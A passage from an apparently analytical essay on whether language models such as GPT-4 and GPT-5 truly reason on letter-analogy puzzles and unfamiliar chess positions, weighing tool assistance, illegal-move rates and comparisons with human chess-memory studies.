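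The code experiment is good evidence that difficulty finding positions in the alphabet hurt GPT-4's performance, and being able to name the next letter doesn't prove that a model can keep track of several steps. In a separate check by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. But difficulty counting letters can't explain the result with the moved gap. Webb and colleagues also limit their claim to analogies, and accept that models may depend on retrieval in other kinds of reasoning.

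#### How far the objection applies to chess

The objection is strongest for the swapped knights and bishops, where GPT-4 had to track the new board without a FEN string. It is weaker for atomic chess, where the positions are the same under both sets of rules and applying the changed rule requires working out each explosion.

In the letter puzzles, counting is separate from seeing the analogy, so a tool can do the counting and leave the analogy to the model. Chess is harder to divide this way, because a model can't apply the rules without knowing which squares are occupied or under attack. Code that drew the board would remove an extra demand, but code that listed the legal moves would do what a test of legality is meant to measure.

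Outside help can hide how often a model fails to find a legal move. In Tang's test, RedPajama found a legal move in 50.8% of positions when it had ten tries, and in 95.3% when a program rejected illegal moves and explained why between tries. The second figure measures the model combined with a program that knew the rules perfectly.

A chess version of the code experiment would need a more limited tool that only reports which piece, if any, is on a given square. If, on random boards, this tool brought GPT-5 at minimal effort close to its usual 97%, the model's main problem would be reading the position. If the tool made little difference, GPT-5 would be failing to use information it had.

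The result on unrecorded positions is the hardest to explain by extra demands, because these positions add no new rule or starting position to remember. GPT-5 at minimal effort still broke the rules far more often on them than on common positions. The unusual FEN strings may account for some of this difference.

### Remembering a board and playing on it

People might also do worse on unfamiliar boards, and the best-known evidence comes from research on memory. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) studied three players, from a novice to a master. The players copied a position that stayed in view and rebuilt other positions from memory after seeing them for five seconds. Their glances at the board and the pauses in their reconstructions showed which pieces they perceived as a group.

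Strong players remember positions from real games much better than weak players do. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, a review of experiments that showed random positions for 3 to 10 seconds, found that strong players generally kept some advantage with these too, though a much smaller one. Many textbooks slightly overstate the difference by saying that the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

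Language models also do much better on familiar boards, but this may not be the same effect, because the memory experiments took the board away. A model with a FEN string in its prompt can refer back to the position for as long as it is allowed to write. A beginner who could replace only a few pieces of a random position from memory could still find a legal move while looking at the board.

Strong players choose good moves partly by recognising familiar groups of pieces, so on a random board they would probably need more time and might play worse. But nothing in the memory research suggests that masters would make illegal moves, such as moving a bishop like a knight or leaving their king in check. Similarly, in Reingold and Sheridan's experiment on detecting checks, unfamiliar piece symbols made players slower but hardly less accurate.

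A fair comparison with human players also has to account for thinking time. A model that answers at once is closer to a player who gets a few seconds, while GPT-5 at moderate effort, which produces about 50 pages of text per random board, is closer to a player who can study the position at leisure. Most people would make some illegal moves after only a glance at a random board.

There is even less evidence about how people play Chess960. Nobody appears to have published how often they attempt illegal moves, and records of online games don't show this because the server accepts only legal moves. There is also no good measure of how much strength people lose. Mészáros and colleagues suppose that people play worse without their memorised openings, but Chess960 ratings can't confirm this because they would stay the same if everyone played equally worse. Comparing the same players' average centipawn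 loss in Chess960 and standard chess would be more informative, provided the comparison allowed for the difficulty of the positions.

Human results on the letter puzzles show that people don't always cope with changes like these. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same whichever alphabet Lewis and Mitchell used. But when the puzzles required one further step of generalisation, replacing the letters with symbols lowered people's accuracy considerably as well. People's accuracy might stay the same or fall on random chess boards with a check, and we can't know which without testing people on them.

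Even if people did well on the random boards, explaining why the models fail would still require an analysis of the models' own errors. Hodel and West point out that adults would probably outscore children on their puzzles, but that this would not show that children can't reason. They used human participants to confirm that the changed puzzles were still solvable. Club players could do the same for the random boards, which would be a fair test of the rules if the players nearly always found a legal move.
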